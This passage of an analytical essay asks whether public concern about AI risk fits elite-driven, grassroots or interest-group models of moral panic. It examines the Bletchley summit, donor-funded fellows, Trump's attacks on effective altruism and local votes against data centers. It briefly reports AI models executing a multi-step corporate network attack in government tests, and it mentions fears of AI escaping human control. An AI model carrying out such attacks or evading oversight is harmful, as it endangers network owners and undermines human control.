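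The subscribers still have to show that the companies made an agreement. Competitors may legally express the same opinion in public, and the three executives would have replied to Amodei in much the same way whether they sincerely feared an accident or wanted a cartel. The companies can't rely on good intentions either, and a court could find against them even if it believed everything they say about the danger. In 1978 the US Supreme Court considered a rule that stopped engineers from bidding against one another on price. Their professional society argued that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings, but the court rejected this defense.

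## Governments, from the Bletchley summit to the White House attack on effective altruism

The elite-engineered model originally described people who govern, such as the judges and ministers in the mugging scare. Applied to AI, it predicts that officials started the concern, or at least promoted it while knowing the danger was exaggerated. But officials have mostly adopted the concern from researchers, campaigners and companies, and the Trump administration has opposed it.

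### How Britain came to host a summit

British officials had known about existential risk from AI for years. In one sentence of the national AI strategy of September 2021, the government promised to take seriously the long-term risk of a general AI with the wrong goals, but little followed. In late March 2023, a week after the Future of Life Institute called for a pause in an open letter, ministers published a white paper in which they promised a "pro-innovation" approach and no new regulator. Ten weeks later Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announced the first global summit on AI safety.

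On May 24 Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in Downing Street, and they discussed risks ranging from disinformation to "existential threats", according to the Inquirer's *UK to work with AI firms to ensure society benefits*. Sunak later recalled that the pace of development was "surprising even to them". The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a story from the New York Times, traces the government's AI Safety Institute to that meeting. On May 30 the Center for AI Safety published its statement on extinction. On June 7 Sunak's office announced the summit in the UK government's *UK to host first global summit on Artificial Intelligence*, which mentioned both the meeting and the experts' warning.

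So ministers repeated a warning that was already on front pages, and they openly credited the people who had made it. Their announcement also looks like a bid for prestige and investment. They wrote that Britain ranked third in the world in AI, that leaving the European Union let it act faster, and that OpenAI and Anthropic had just opened London offices.

Sunak did little to frighten voters, although his party was far behind in the polls and a diversion would have been useful to him. In a speech a week before the summit he said that in the most extreme case humanity could lose control of AI completely, then told people not to lose sleep over it. He pushed harder in private diplomacy. Milligan and Deutsch (2023), in *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI*, reported that he wanted other governments to describe AI as capable of "catastrophic harm". Someone trying to distract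 the public would more likely have made the stronger warnings in public.

The summit took place at Bletchley Park, the wartime codebreaking center, on November 1 and 2, 2023. A week later Matt Clifford, the technology investor who had represented Sunak in preparing it, explained the reasoning behind it to Parliament's Science, Innovation and Technology Committee (*Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)*, 2023). GPT-4 had reportedly cost about $60 million to train, and he expected the next year's models to get between 10 and 100 times that investment. More investment makes models more capable, but nobody could predict what they would be able to do. He thought the risk from the models available at the time was relatively low.

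Later events have supported the part of that forecast that concerned misuse. In April 2026 Anthropic kept its Mythos model from the public because it feared the model could find and exploit flaws in computer networks. The British institute found that new models from Anthropic and OpenAI could carry out a 32-step attack on a corporate network much faster than a skilled hacker, who would need about 20 hours. These results are much weaker evidence about whether AI will escape human control.

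Clifford also told the committee that in the summer he would probably have been satisfied just to put AI safety on the international agenda. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, went further and signed a declaration on the risks. They also commissioned a scientific report, which Yoshua Bengio agreed to chair. Nine developers agreed to let governments test their next models before release. The British government therefore amplified the alarm deliberately.

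### Advisers, fellows and their donors

Critics attributed ministers' choice of this concern over others to the influence of wealthy donors. The British magazine Spiked (2023) wrote that "the weirdos have captured Westminster" and blamed money from Dustin Moskovitz, Open Philanthropy's main donor, and from Sam Bankman-Fried. Both men had supported effective altruism, a movement that urges people to use evidence and reason to do as much good as possible. Some of its followers came to think that preventing an AI catastrophe was among the best ways to do so, and its donors fund much of the work on AI safety.

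Byline Times' *Inside the UK's Frontier Artificial Intelligence Taskforce* (2023) examined the backgrounds of people involved in the taskforce, which the government had set up with £100 million and which later became the AI Safety Institute. One of its two listed expert researchers was David Krueger, who had proposed the one-sentence format of the extinction statement. Byline Times reported that he had received about $2.3 million from effective altruist bodies. It didn't explain what the money was for, and academics often use grants of that size to run a laboratory. Another member, Paul Christiano, had worked at OpenAI and advised Open Philanthropy. Clifford's company had taken investment from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. Computer Weekly quoted the taskforce's own report that its researchers had experience at DeepMind, the Center for AI Safety and similar organisations.

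The department in charge did not answer Byline Times' questions. The taskforce had written that all appointments would comply with the department's normal conflict-of-interest policy. Its chair, the investor Ian Hogarth, was an early backer of Anthropic and sold his stake after joining the taskforce. Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023, and by May 2026 it looked as if it might soon be worth $900 billion, so the sale turned out to be very expensive. Few people would give up an investment like that for a cause they thought was bogus, though Hogarth couldn't have known how much the shares would rise, and keeping them would have been hard to defend.

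These ties show how the concern reached ministers, but not that anyone deceived them. In 2023 a government looking for people who had studied dangerous abilities in language models could find few outside the AI companies and the institutes that these donors supported. According to the UK government, the advisory board also had members from elsewhere, including Helen Stokes-Lampard, a general practitioner who chaired the Academy of Medical Royal Colleges.

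Shortly before the summit, The Record reported, the government dismissed the independent board that advised it on data ethics and AI. The board belonged to a center that ministers created in 2018 and once described as a possible watchdog over the public sector's use of algorithms. Its dismissal removed an official channel for people worried about AI's present harms, at a time when those worried about future harms were gaining several.

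Sunak and Clifford later went to work for Anthropic, a company they had dealt with as officials. Sunak became a senior adviser after leaving office and said he would give the pay to charity. The UK government's *Advice Letter Rishi Sunak Senior Advisor Anthropic PBC* acknowledged a "reasonable concern" that his appointment could seem to offer unfair access and influence, and noted that he would not advise on British policy. Clifford joined in 2026, according to AInauten's *Architect of British government’s AI strategy joins Anthropic*. Both moves are fair grounds for stricter rules on former officials, but they are weak evidence about the men's motives in 2023. Neither could have counted on a job years later, and someone who really feared AI might well choose the company that talks about the danger most.

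In Washington, donors paid some staff salaries directly. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, which The Chronicle of Philanthropy calls a pipeline of tech-savvy public servants, trains fellows and places them in Senate offices, federal departments and think tanks for a year or two. Open Philanthropy was its first funder. *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023) summarizes a Politico investigation that found Open Philanthropy was funding more than a dozen AI fellows. The three senators leading work on AI legislation with Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, each had one of these fellows. So did Senator Richard Blumenthal, who wanted to license AI developers and whose fellow had come straight from OpenAI.

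The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* reported that Open Philanthropy gave Horizon $2.9 million in seed funding and that another of Moskovitz's organizations gave it $11.8 million in 2023. It counted nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones. Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, called the arrangement a conflict of interest. Horizon replied that it takes no policy positions and doesn't screen fellows for ideology, and that the offices they join direct their work. Some fellows have published essays against the apocalyptic arguments.

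Lazzaro called this influence covert, which is an exaggeration. A 1970 law allows nonprofits to pay such salaries, and Horizon publishes profiles of its fellows. If donors placed the fellows there to make Congress afraid of AI, the results were modest. In their May 2024 plan, Schumer and the three senators asked for at least $32 billion a year for AI research and left most questions of regulation to committees.

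The donors may have mattered more on export controls, the limits on selling advanced chips to China. At least two fellows worked on them, and Senator Jim Banks, who hosted another, proposed a bill to give American buyers priority for the best chips. His office didn't reply when the Washington Examiner asked whether the fellow had helped with the bill. But national security hawks wanted export controls for their own reasons, so the fellows faced little resistance.

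### The American reversal

President Biden signed an executive order on AI on October 30, 2023, two days before the Bletchley summit. It required developers to tell the government about their safety tests if they trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, more than anyone was then known to have used. Most of the order dealt with more immediate issues such as discrimination, privacy and jobs.

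Biden's officials drew their concern about AI from many sources. Jason Matheny, who runs the RAND Corporation, a research organization with large government contracts, told colleagues that month that RAND's analyses had "informed" a coming White House action. He had earlier founded the Georgetown center that Open Philanthropy funded. The head of a think tank has reason to claim influence, though, and there were also less organized influences. Bruce Reed, Biden's deputy chief of staff, told the Associated Press that the president had become more worried after watching a *Mission: Impossible* film whose villain is a rogue AI.

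Donald Trump undid the order on his first day back in office. His government's later record is less consistent than its speeches suggest.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| January 2025 | Trump revokes Biden's order |
| February 2025 | Vice President Vance tells a summit in Paris that "hand-wringing about safety" won't win the AI future |
| July 2025 | The Senate votes 99 to 1 to drop a ban on state AI rules that the White House had supported |
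| December 2025 | Trump orders the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws |
| May 2026 | The administration considers rules for vetting new models, partly resembling Britain's approach |
| June 2026 | The government takes Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days |
| September 2026 | Trump calls the idea of an AI takeover a hoax |

The AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, thinks the early agreement on guardrails was superficial. It points out that the government changed its language about as fast as Sam Altman changed his mind about regulation.

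Polls suggest that public concern didn't fade after Trump withdrew official support. As in the worked example, this counts against the idea that the previous government had engineered the concern. But the evidence is weaker than it looks, because the officials were replaced rather than changing their views. Those who left could keep warning from outside the government, as could the companies and the British.

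The events of May and June 2026 are more informative, because an administration that disliked AI rules considered some anyway, about a month after Anthropic judged a model too dangerous to release. The objectivist account explains this more easily than popular anxiety or a diversion does, since it predicts that evidence will sometimes push people to act against their inclinations.

### "Americanism, not effective altruism"

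Two days after Anthropic's Dario Amodei published his September call to slow down, Trump told Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, "The whole thing is a hoax." *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026) reported that Trump also compared fears of AI to "Russiagate" and his own impeachments. The Pentagon posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism", and Emil Michael, one of its under secretaries, traced the push for AI safety to a "pretty dystopian" ideology. Within days, *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign* (Gold, 2026) described an effort to cast effective altruists as the enemy. A week later, *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) reported that the president's allies were trying to make Amodei the face of AI "doomerism".

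The administration's main argument is that if the United States slows down and China doesn't, China may lead in a technology that matters to armies and economies. Doescher (2026), in *Trump understands the real risk is if AI isn't powerful enough*, defends that order of priorities. The argument has force, and Amodei himself gives a version of it when he rejects a pause. But it doesn't depend on AI risk being a hoax, because a person could believe that AI might destroy humanity and still think that a slowdown by one country would make things worse.

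David Sacks, who used to run AI policy at the White House, said in 2025 that a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of organizations linked to effective altruism was pushing for regulation. Open Philanthropy told Fortune (2025) at the time that it supports nonpartisan work on both the benefits and the risks of AI. The Foundation for Freedom Online's *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026) makes a similar charge to Sacks's. Amodei has never identified as an effective altruist, although *Time* found deep ties to the movement among Anthropic's early staff and funders.

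Sacks and Trump are in effect proposing two different models of the alarm. An industrial complex of donors and institutes is an interest group, and that description, though derogatory, is largely right for the open letters of 2023. A hoax requires people who know the claim is false. The administration has produced no evidence of that, and the involvement of rich donors isn't evidence of it.

Critics answer that the attack itself is the diversion. *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) describes it as culture-war rhetoric meant to discredit broad public anxiety before it leads to legislation. On this account, the administration fears that the US will lose ground to China and that the stock market, which AI shares have held up, will fall. Truthdig's *Why Trump Opted for Existential AI Risks* (2026) adds that once officials treat American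 leadership in AI as a matter of national security, they can call any slowdown dangerous.

This is the elite-engineered model applied to a different threat. Officials promote fear of a small movement to distract people from a problem they don't want to address. Effective altruists make a better folk devil than AI companies because few people know any and they are easy to caricature. Forlini cites a 2024 survey of the movement in which 70 percent of respondents leaned left, 69 percent were male and the average age was about 32. Much of what Cohen looked for is present, including denunciations from high office and the claim that something deeper is wrong with the people concerned.

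If the attack was an attempt to start a panic, it mostly failed, because the public doesn't share the hostility. *Politico* found that 63 percent of Americans see at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity, so most people evidently don't regard the worry as confined to a sect.

The critics also face the same problem of motive as everyone else who uses this model. Officials benefit if effective altruism takes the blame, but they may sincerely think it is dangerous. Their conduct doesn't show whether they are sincere. Taking a company's models off the market seems inconsistent with calling the danger a hoax, but someone can worry about what hackers or China might do with AI and still find the idea of a robot takeover ridiculous.

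### The calls for control in November 2026

Other governments were moving the opposite way by then. On November 9, France, Canada, four other countries and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (November 2026) that the text promises outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but sets no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Without the two leading AI powers, the call shows little more than that several governments want to be seen acting on the concern.

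Two weeks later the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked countries to agree within a year on a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, November 2026). He had openly traced his concern to AI developers in June 2023, when he described the alarm bells about AI as "loudest from the developers who design it".

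Britain's Andy Burnham went furthest. On November 30 he told a parliamentary committee that AI able to improve itself was bringing the world to a "dangerous tipping point", and that humans must always keep control. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out four guardrails covering human control, disclosure of risks, independent checks and beneficial use. Burnham wants the G20 countries to adopt them next year as a "Manchester Compact".

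Burnham heard the warning through the same channels as Sunak. He had spoken to Amodei and Hassabis two days before, and the AI Security Institute, formerly the AI Safety Institute, had sent him a letter. *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) quotes the letter as stating that there are "no known methods" for making a model consistently act as its developers intend. One of the letter's two signatories was the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, who had led the work on the Bletchley summit as Sunak's adviser, according to the Oxford Martin School's *Henry de Zoete*. So a Labour prime minister was acting on advice from a Conservative predecessor's former adviser. This continuity gives the concern a base inside the state that doesn't depend on who wins elections, but it also means that the two warnings are not independent.

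Burnham supported his case with a recent cyberattack on the ministry that pays welfare benefits. He thought its speed and nature suggested that the attackers had used AI tools, but the investigation wasn't finished. Even if he is right, the attack was people misusing AI, which would be little evidence about whether AI will start building itself without human control. Officials, like campaigners, can use evidence of one risk to support claims about another.

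He also wants international principles before a dedicated British AI law, as Business Quarter reported in *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (December 2026). A skeptic could conclude that he doesn't believe his own warning. A more charitable reading is that a British law would have limited force over companies that build most of their models in America.

### Security agencies

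Intelligence services have the most plausible motive in government to exaggerate, since a new threat can bring them money, staff and access to the best models. They have been close to the British effort throughout. The head of GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, sat on the 2023 taskforce's advisory board, and a former GCHQ official, Adam Beaumont, was the institute's interim director in the spring of 2026. Clifford told MPs that companies can't test adequately for the worst cyber and biological threats because they lack the knowledge that states have. He is probably right, and this also gives the agencies a permanent role.

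In February 2025 Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Opinio Juris' *The UK’s Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (2025) calls the wider change in policy a sharp turn. The change brought the subject closer to the security agencies' usual work. The institute shares much of its research only with certain government bodies and companies, so outsiders can't fully check whether its alarm is in proportion to the risk.

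The institute's findings are partly checked by the developers, who are told about the flaws and have commercial reasons to dispute a false alarm. By the institute's account, they try to fix the flaws instead. No leaked document shows an agency privately dismissing a danger it had publicized.

Security experts also disagree. James Lewis of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, dismisses existential risk from AI as "nonsense with no basis in fact" in CSIS's *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*. He lists earlier panics that came to nothing, such as the population bomb and peak oil. He also mocks a pundit who predicted in 2019 that the next pandemic would kill tens of millions, and answers that Covid-19 killed 7 million in three years. That is roughly the number of confirmed deaths, but the World Health Organization estimated about 15 million excess deaths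 in the first two years alone, so the pundit was much closer than Lewis allows. His list also leaves out warnings that came true, such as the one about the ozone layer.

The White House's hostility rules out the simplest version of the elite-engineered model, in which the American government now promotes fear of AI for its own ends. But we can't infer from it what Biden's staff or British intelligence officers believed in 2023. The case that they didn't engineer the alarm is based on the order of events and how openly officials named their sources, and private files could still overturn it.

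## Local opposition to data centers

For years American officials tried to attract data centers. Ohio's legislature set tax incentives for them in 2013, and Indiana's in 2019. *How Data Center Organizers Do Their Work, and Where It Goes Next* (Totoni, Gustafson and Jackson, 2026) explains that tax cuts had also left many towns desperate for new commercial revenue. Officials who want a data center have no reason to frighten people about it, so the elite-engineered model fits the opposition badly. The grassroots model seems to fit much better, since residents can read about a site in the local paper and object without anyone explaining AI to them.

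### From a group chat to a ban

Monterey Park, a city of 60,000 near Los Angeles, has one of the best-documented fights. In November 2025, someone in a group chat for monitoring immigration enforcement asked whether anyone knew about a data center proposed for the city, and no one did. *The ripple effects of organizing against data centers* (2026) reports that two members of the chat, Hrag Balian and Emily Chu, a married couple with backgrounds in technology, then read more than a thousand pages about the project, some of which they got through public records requests. They calculated that it would triple the city's electricity consumption. When they went to a public hearing on the project, the council chambers were empty.

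The couple contacted San Gabriel Valley Progressive Action, a regional activist group, which backed their campaign. Over the next two months they and their allies held dozens of teach-ins, knocked on doors and collected thousands of signatures. More than a hundred residents came to the city council's January meeting. They objected to the power use, the 12 million gallons of cooling water a year, the exhaust from diesel generators and the risk of chemicals getting into the groundwater. The council passed a moratorium at that meeting and in March put a permanent ban on the ballot. The developer, StratCap, withdrew its proposal that spring.

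Voters approved the ban in June. Montminy (2026), in *Data Centers on the Ballot*, counts six local measures that came to a vote before November, and voters sided against data centers in all six.

Monterey Park doesn't fit the grassroots model perfectly. In that model, anxiety is already widespread before anyone voices it, but Balian said that "nobody in this community seemed to know anything about this". He and Chu were claims-makers, and an established activist group joined them before most residents had heard of the project. However, the project's own paperwork prompted the couple's concern, which is how concern should start under the objectivist account.

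Totoni and colleagues found similar beginnings elsewhere. Between July and September 2026, they interviewed 25 participants in local fights over data centers, many of whom had never tried to influence local government before. Participants raised money with online appeals, collection buckets, yard signs and T-shirts. One recalled calling 55 to 70 lawyers from a car, most of whom didn't pick up. The study's picture may be skewed, because one of its three writers is a community organizer in Indiana and people whose campaigns never got going are hard to find and interview. Still, the fundraising and cold calls suggest that these campaigns had no rich sponsor.

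### The votes of November 2026

On November 3, 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local ballot measures on data centers. The side opposing development won 40 of them, by Ballotpedia's count. Mills (2026), in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*, splits the 40 into 27 restrictions that voters approved and 13 pro-development proposals that they rejected. People who are unsure about a ballot question often vote no, which could explain some of the 13 rejections but would have made the 27 approvals harder to win.

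The table gives examples. The margins come from *Voters overwhelmingly reject data centers in local referenda* (Miller, 2026) and Ballotpedia's *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026*. Most of the results without margins come from *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026). Port Washington voted in the spring and the other places in November.

| Place | Question | Result |
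|---|---|---|
| Port Washington, Wisconsin | Require voter approval for tax-financing districts above $10 million | Passed, 66 to 34 percent |
| Joliet, Illinois | Advisory: should the council approve data centers for AI? | Nearly 80 percent against |
| Chouteau Township, Illinois | Advisory: support for future data centers | 83 percent against |
| Granite City, Nameoki and Venice townships, Illinois | The same | At least 74 percent against in each |
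| Conneaut, Defiance, Oregon and Sunbury, Ohio | Ban data centers that use more than 25 megawatts | Passed |
| Granville, Hubbard, Piqua, Upper Sandusky and Urbana, Ohio | Ban data centers outright | Passed |
| Boulder City, Nevada | Allow data centers in part of the Eldorado Valley | Rejected |
| Janesville, Wisconsin | Require voter approval for a project above $450 million on a former factory site | Passed |
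| Harwood, North Dakota | Require extra review of industrial projects, including data centers | Rejected, the industry's only win |

*Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) reports that 77 percent of voters across all the measures voted against data centers. But these were not typical towns. *Ohio leads states in number of local ballot measures on data centers* (Byrne, 2026) found in September that 31 of the 38 measures then scheduled or already decided had qualified through citizens' petitions, so most of the votes took place where opponents had already organized. Ohio alone had 21 of the 41 November measures. The 40-to-1 result shows that organized opponents nearly always win, but it doesn't show how an average American town would vote.

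Some descriptions also make the measures sound stricter than they were. Totoni and colleagues write that 40 moratoriums passed on election day, but Montminy classifies only 24 of the year's 50 measures as bans or moratoriums, and ten were advisory questions.

City councils and state governments have also restricted data centers without a popular vote. Aton (2026) reported in *Coming to a county near you* that by August most states had at least one city or county that had moved to pause construction. New York has paused new hyperscale data centers, the largest kind, statewide. *More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash* (Greenwood, 2026) reports that six days after the election, the council in Edmond, Oklahoma, voted 5 to 0 to extend its moratorium to June 30, 2027. Memphis has a temporary pause and is drafting permanent rules. Luccioni and LaCroix list pauses outside the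 United States, in Hamilton, Ontario, and in Thailand.

### Voters moved before their parties did

The legal scholar Nathaniel Persily, whom Mills quotes, sees little difference in how Democratic and Republican areas voted on data centers. He gave no figures, but local reports fit his impression. In Effingham County, Georgia, where OpenAI plans a huge campus, residents formed an alliance against it within about a month of the announcement, according to the Statesboro Herald's *A grassroots alliance*. The Coastal Courier's *Group crosses party, age lines to unite against data centers* describes Democrats and Republicans, newcomers and lifelong residents working together there.

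Politicians are much more divided. Data Center Watch's *Support for Data Center Regulation Gains Ground in 2026 Midterm Elections* (2026) found that, among candidates who won seats in Congress, 23 percent of Democrats but only 3 percent of Republicans publicly backed bans or moratoriums. If party leaders had created the opposition, Republican voters should have been much less hostile to data centers than Democratic voters. But Republican towns restricted data centers with hardly any encouragement from their members of Congress.

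Some leaders seem to have followed public opinion. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns, told the same *Newsweek* panel as Persily that Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, and Josh Shapiro, the Democratic governor of Pennsylvania, grew more skeptical of data centers as the election approached. Mamo read this as a response to public pressure, though he hadn't seen their private polling.

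### Environmental groups, donors and copied laws

National environmental groups have a lot to gain from the fight against data centers. The Green New Deal Network, a coalition of climate, labor and social justice organizations, closed at the end of 2025, after President Trump's return left the climate movement with few prospects in Washington. Its campaigns director, Saul Levin, had already started a group chat to help opponents of data centers organize. By June 2026 the chat was more than a year old and had about 350 members, according to *Climate activists take on a new foe* (Yoder, 2026). *‘A better way to be relevant’* (Colman, 2026) reported that the cause had given environmental groups a new fundraising pitch.

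The national groups mostly joined a fight that was already going on, as one would expect of organizations that had just lost their main cause. Levin's chat is older than the Monterey Park campaign, which could suggest that national organizers came first to someone who looked only at 2025 and 2026, but other local campaigns began earlier. In Prince William County, Virginia, residents were fighting a vast data center development in 2022, before ChatGPT came out. The chair of the county board, who supported the project, lost her 2023 primary to an opponent of it. Mahoney traces the current movement to Memphis, where Black-led local groups challenged the pollution from a data center belonging to Elon Musk's xAI.

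A quarrel in November 2026 suggests that big donors don't control the opposition either. The Rockefeller Foundation, one of the country's largest climate funders, had supported private talks on terms for building data centers "responsibly", with participants from Google, Microsoft, Anthropic, Nvidia and the Sierra Club. More than a hundred smaller groups with far less money demanded an end to the talks, and the Natural Resources Defense Council threatened to leave unless community groups got a place in them. The organizers then called off that week's meeting, according to *Climate funders convened a data center forum. They triggered a reckoning* (2026), a Politico story reposted by the Governors' Wind Energy Coalition. But some of the critics have wealthy supporters too. The Hive Fund, which called the talks "top-down", received $60 million from the philanthropist MacKenzie Scott in 2025.

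Towns copy one another, so the 41 measures were not all devised independently. Many use the same threshold of 25 megawatts, which also appeared in a proposed amendment to Ohio's constitution. In Iowa, a statewide group called Neighbors vs Data Centers holds meetings to teach residents how to organize, though only a handful came to one in Marshalltown, according to the Times Republican's *Lessons on fighting data centers shared during meeting at library Saturday* (2026). The interest-group model explains how the tactics and legal wording spread, but it explains much less about why 80 percent of a town would vote for such a measure.

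Supporters of the Ohio amendment needed 413,487 signatures by July 1 and didn't get them. Campaigns with rich backers usually hire people to collect signatures, so the failure suggests that this one had no such backer, although it also had only about three months to collect them.

Comparing towns that received outside help with similar towns that didn't would provide better evidence than any of this, but no researcher seems to have done it.

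### Astroturfing

Astroturfing means presenting a paid or centrally organized campaign as spontaneous public feeling. Some technology investors and executives say that China is behind the opposition to data centers, but Brumfiel (2026), in *The theory taking the rich by storm*, found that they offered little direct evidence. Masley (2026) reviewed the main reports in *I'm very skeptical that China has played a meaningful role* and found ineffective bot accounts, critical coverage in Chinese state media, and fringe American groups funded by a billionaire sympathetic to the Chinese government. In one or two places, those groups had helped many angry locals block a project. Masley thinks the overall effect was negligible. He favors economic growth and has little sympathy for the opponents' politics, so he had reason to welcome the opposite result.

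A petition in Marana, Arizona, is harder to interpret. A group called Arizonans for Responsible Development collected about 2,800 signatures against a data center, then asked to withdraw them. A company on the developer's side sued to make the town accept the withdrawal, and a different group sued to preserve the petition. The first group may have had some aim other than stopping the project, or it may have given up because the town clerk had already ruled the signatures invalid on a technicality.

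The clearest evidence of astroturfing is on the industry's side. In Port Washington, Wisconsin, where OpenAI, Oracle and Vantage are building a data center, a political operative approached at least one writer about posting favorable comments on social media, according to *Manufactured consent* (Kertscher, 2026). A group called Oregon Connects registered as a nonprofit days before Oregon's legislature paused a tax break for data centers, and then began running advertisements. The Corvallis Advocate's *Pro-Data Center Ads Target Oregon, Here's Who's Behind Them* (2026) found similar videos from similarly named groups in Ohio and Pennsylvania. *AI Money Floods State Fights Over Data Centers* (Moore, 2026) reports that another group, Build American AI, says it has $50 million to campaign for data centers.

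None of this proves that the opposition is spontaneous, because both sides of a dispute can be fake. But more of the known spending on persuasion favored the industry, and the industry still lost 40 of 41 votes, so money can hardly have decided them.

### Electricity bills or artificial intelligence?

Luccioni and LaCroix attribute the backlash to the strain that rapid data center construction put on local power grids and water supplies. They also think protesters are confused about their target. Posters at protests against AI show killer robots and surveillance cameras alongside statistics on how much water chatbots use. Vandals in Montreal wrote "BURN THE DATA CENTERS" on the walls of Mila, a research institute.

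The material explanation fits Monterey Park well. All of the residents' reported complaints would apply equally to a data center that stored family photos. The explanation also fits northern Florida, where the organizer Jamil Davis was knocking on doors for Black Voters Matter. Davis told Mahoney that people brought up utility bills and data centers almost every time.

Most of the laws are about size and money too. A 25-megawatt limit applies whatever the computers are doing. The Port Washington measure covers any large tax-financing district, so it could apply to a shopping mall. Joliet's question did mention AI, and nearly 80 percent of voters there said no. In the four Illinois townships that voted on data centers in general, between 74 and 83 percent said no. The comparison is rough because the voters were different, but mentioning AI made no obvious difference.

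Residents also have concerns unrelated to their bills. The Republican pollster Brent Buchanan told the *Newsweek* panel that people in his focus groups called data centers "soulless" buildings where "nobody actually works". Some wondered whether the buildings would increase surveillance. Mamo heard voters complain that the world was "spinning faster" and slipping out of their control. Persily thinks AI executives' warnings about job losses and other dangers made these anxieties worse. In Frederick County, Maryland, opponents had gathered 24,053 signatures by March 2026 for a referendum on rezoning land for data centers. A photograph in Shah (2026), *Community Backlash to AI Data Centers Is Growing Across the U.S*, shows demonstrators in Frederick that July at a protest described in the caption as "against artificial intelligence".

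One exchange in Buchanan's focus groups helps distinguish the two explanations. When someone explained that data centers also run services such as GPS navigation and Netflix, participants answered that those already worked fine and asked why anyone needed more. If AI had been their main objection, hearing about other uses should have softened it. They seem to have objected mainly to a large, ugly building that would not benefit them, owned by companies they already distrusted.

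The wider fears were about jobs, surveillance and loss of control over their lives. None of the residents in these accounts brought up human extinction or machines escaping human control. Local opposition therefore overlaps with concern about AI but has very little to do with existential risk. Campaigners against superintelligence would be wrong to count the November votes as support for their cause, and critics would also be wrong to attribute anger over a substation to the 2023 open letters. The overlap may grow, since AI companies are now the best-known customers for data centers and banning the buildings is one of the few ways a town can vote against AI.

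### When the costs can be measured

People can already measure the harm a data center does, unlike the harm from a future AI catastrophe. Anyone with a meter can check its electricity use, water use and noise, so people can ask whether each complaint is out of proportion to the harm.

The Monterey Park data center would have used 12 million gallons of water a year, or about 33,000 gallons a day. A typical American household uses about 300 gallons a day, so the data center would have used as much as 110 households in a city with roughly 20,000, which is a weak reason to ban it. Tripling the city's electricity use is a much stronger reason, if Balian and Chu calculated correctly. The same campaign used both figures, and sincere people often use weak arguments alongside strong ones.

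Higher demand for electricity raises customers' bills if they have to pay for the new power plants and lines, and in the region that includes Ohio they pay part of that cost. The independent monitor of PJM, the grid operator for all or part of 13 states, calculated in 2025 that demand from data centers had added $9.3 billion to one year's cost of reserving enough generating capacity. Ohio residents who blame data centers for their bills therefore have some basis for it, though they may be wrong about the amount. Ohio also gives data centers a tax exemption, which cost the state about eleven times what officials had projected for 2025, according to Totoni and colleagues.

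Some of the reaction does look excessive. Hollis, Maine, votes on December 8 on a 180-day moratorium on data centers above a certain size. The day after the November election, the town's select board lowered that threshold from 25,000 square feet to 2,500, including parking and access roads, which is about the size of a large family house (McCauley 2026, *Voters have decided on 47 measures related to data centers in 2026*). Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* reports that governments elsewhere have adopted restrictions before any developer has proposed a project. Goode and Ben-Yehuda would also notice how quickly opinion changed, since national polls went from an even split on living near a data center to 71 percent opposed in nine months.

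However, towns often pause development before anyone has applied to build, because a town that waits for an application may have to judge the project under its old rules. A six-month delay is also much less severe than a twenty-year prison sentence for a mugging. The opposition does show some of the hostility that a moral panic requires. Sherrod Brown won a Senate seat in Ohio after calling his opponent "the face of data centers", and fights over data centers have led to recall elections. But voting out an official over a zoning decision is mostly a normal use of local elections.

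A dispute over measurable harms can therefore become a panic, but this one mostly hasn't. The complaints about AI come closest. The talk of soulless buildings and a world out of control has the "it's not just this" quality that Garland described, and it can't be checked by measurement.

Recent company offers may soon show how much of the opposition to data centers is about money. In November OpenAI published a framework under which developers would disclose their water and energy use and pay for the grid investments their projects require. Anthropic has promised millions of dollars to towns that host its data centers. If residents mainly object to the costs, opposition should fall noticeably in places that get such terms, but residents who still vote no probably had other objections too.

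## Paid campaigns for and against AI alarm

The organizations behind the 2023 letters mainly wanted to reach governments and other experts. Since about 2025, they and several newer groups have also paid to reach the public. AI industry investors and executives have spent heavily over the same period, partly to tell people that rich donors invented the fear of AI.

### From institutions to the public

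For years, many people in AI safety deliberately avoided engaging the public because they feared that publicity would start a race to build superintelligence, according to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*. They had some reason to fear this, since Bostrom's *Superintelligence* partly inspired the founding of OpenAI. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* reports that wealthy technology donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars over a decade urging elite institutions to take the risk seriously.

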